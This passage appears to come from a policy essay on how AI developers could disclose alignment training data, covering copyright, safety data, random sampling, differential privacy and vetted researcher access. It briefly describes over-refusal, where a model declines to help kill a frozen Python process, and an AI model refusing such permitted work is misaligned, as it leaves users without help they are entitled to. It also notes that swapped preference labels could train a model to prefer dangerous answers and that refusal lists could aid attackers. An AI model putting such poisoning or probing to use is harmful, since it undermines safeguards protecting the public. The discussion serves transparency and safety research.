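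A list of sources can also help people who sue the developer, such as The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that none of the summaries it had found mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits. Developers understandably want to avoid lawsuits, but that is a poor reason for the public to accept secrecy, since the EU wants these summaries partly to help people enforce their rights. The reason also applies less to answers that a company commissioned than to books and news articles it copied.

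Finally, safety examples can be misused. A preference pair may contain a useful answer to a dangerous request as the rejected option, and someone could swap the labels to train a model to prefer the dangerous answer. For closed models, a full list of refusals might also help attackers find requests the developer overlooked.

This argument is weaker for open-weight models, because anyone can already test them without limit, and even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken their refusals. The Tülu 3 team published its safety data. Other developers could publish the requests and refusals but leave out the dangerous answers. For a few subjects, such as making biological weapons, even the requests may reveal too much, and a developer could reasonably withhold those too.

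### Releasing part of the data

The instructions to annotators would be the easiest thing to release, because they contain no user conversations and usually no dangerous answers. They would show what the developer meant the model to do, but not whether the annotators followed the instructions.

A random sample of the data could show that. If a mistake affects one example in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case. In the OLMo 2 study by Xiao and Aranguri, the suspect pairs made up about 8 per cent of the preference data, so a random sample of 1,000 would have contained about 80. Researchers could have noticed the pattern in that sample, though they couldn't have repeated the full DPO training to confirm its effect. The sample has to be random because a few examples chosen by the developer, like those in Meta's paper on Llama 3.1, don't show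 how common a problem is in the full data.

Where privacy is the obstacle, a developer could release synthetic examples made with differential privacy. This is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what comes out. If A is the program that generates the synthetic data, and D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one record, then for any set of possible outputs S,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S).

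A smaller ε means more privacy. If ε is 0.1, including someone's conversation can make any result at most about 11 per cent more likely, so the output reveals very little about whether it was included.

The protection weakens if one person supplied many records. For an annotator who wrote 100 examples, the exponent becomes 100 × 0.1 = 10, and the limit rises from a factor of 1.11 to about 22,000, which is no real protection. The developer would have to treat all of that annotator's work as one record and add more random noise. Noise tends to hide rare examples first, including the unusual borderline requests that outsiders would most like to see. Private synthetic data might therefore be good enough to teach a model to follow instructions in Wolof, but would be a poor way to learn why Llama refuses a particular question.

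Developers could also answer questions about the data without releasing them. The Commission already recommends that they tell copyright holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular website. They could similarly report how many harmless requests in their alignment data contain the word "kill" and how many of those the example answers refuse. Those counts would do much to explain why a model won't help a user kill a frozen Python process. But outsiders would have to trust the developer's counts, and someone could work out what individual records contain by asking repeated questions.

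Vetted researchers could do more if they worked with the real data on the developer's computers. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers access to some data from very large online platforms. With similar access to alignment data, researchers could remove suspect examples, retrain the model and publish the result without copying anyone's conversations. Someone would have to decide who qualifies, and other scientists couldn't easily check the findings. A team building a Wolof assistant would get little direct benefit, because it needs examples it can take away and train on.
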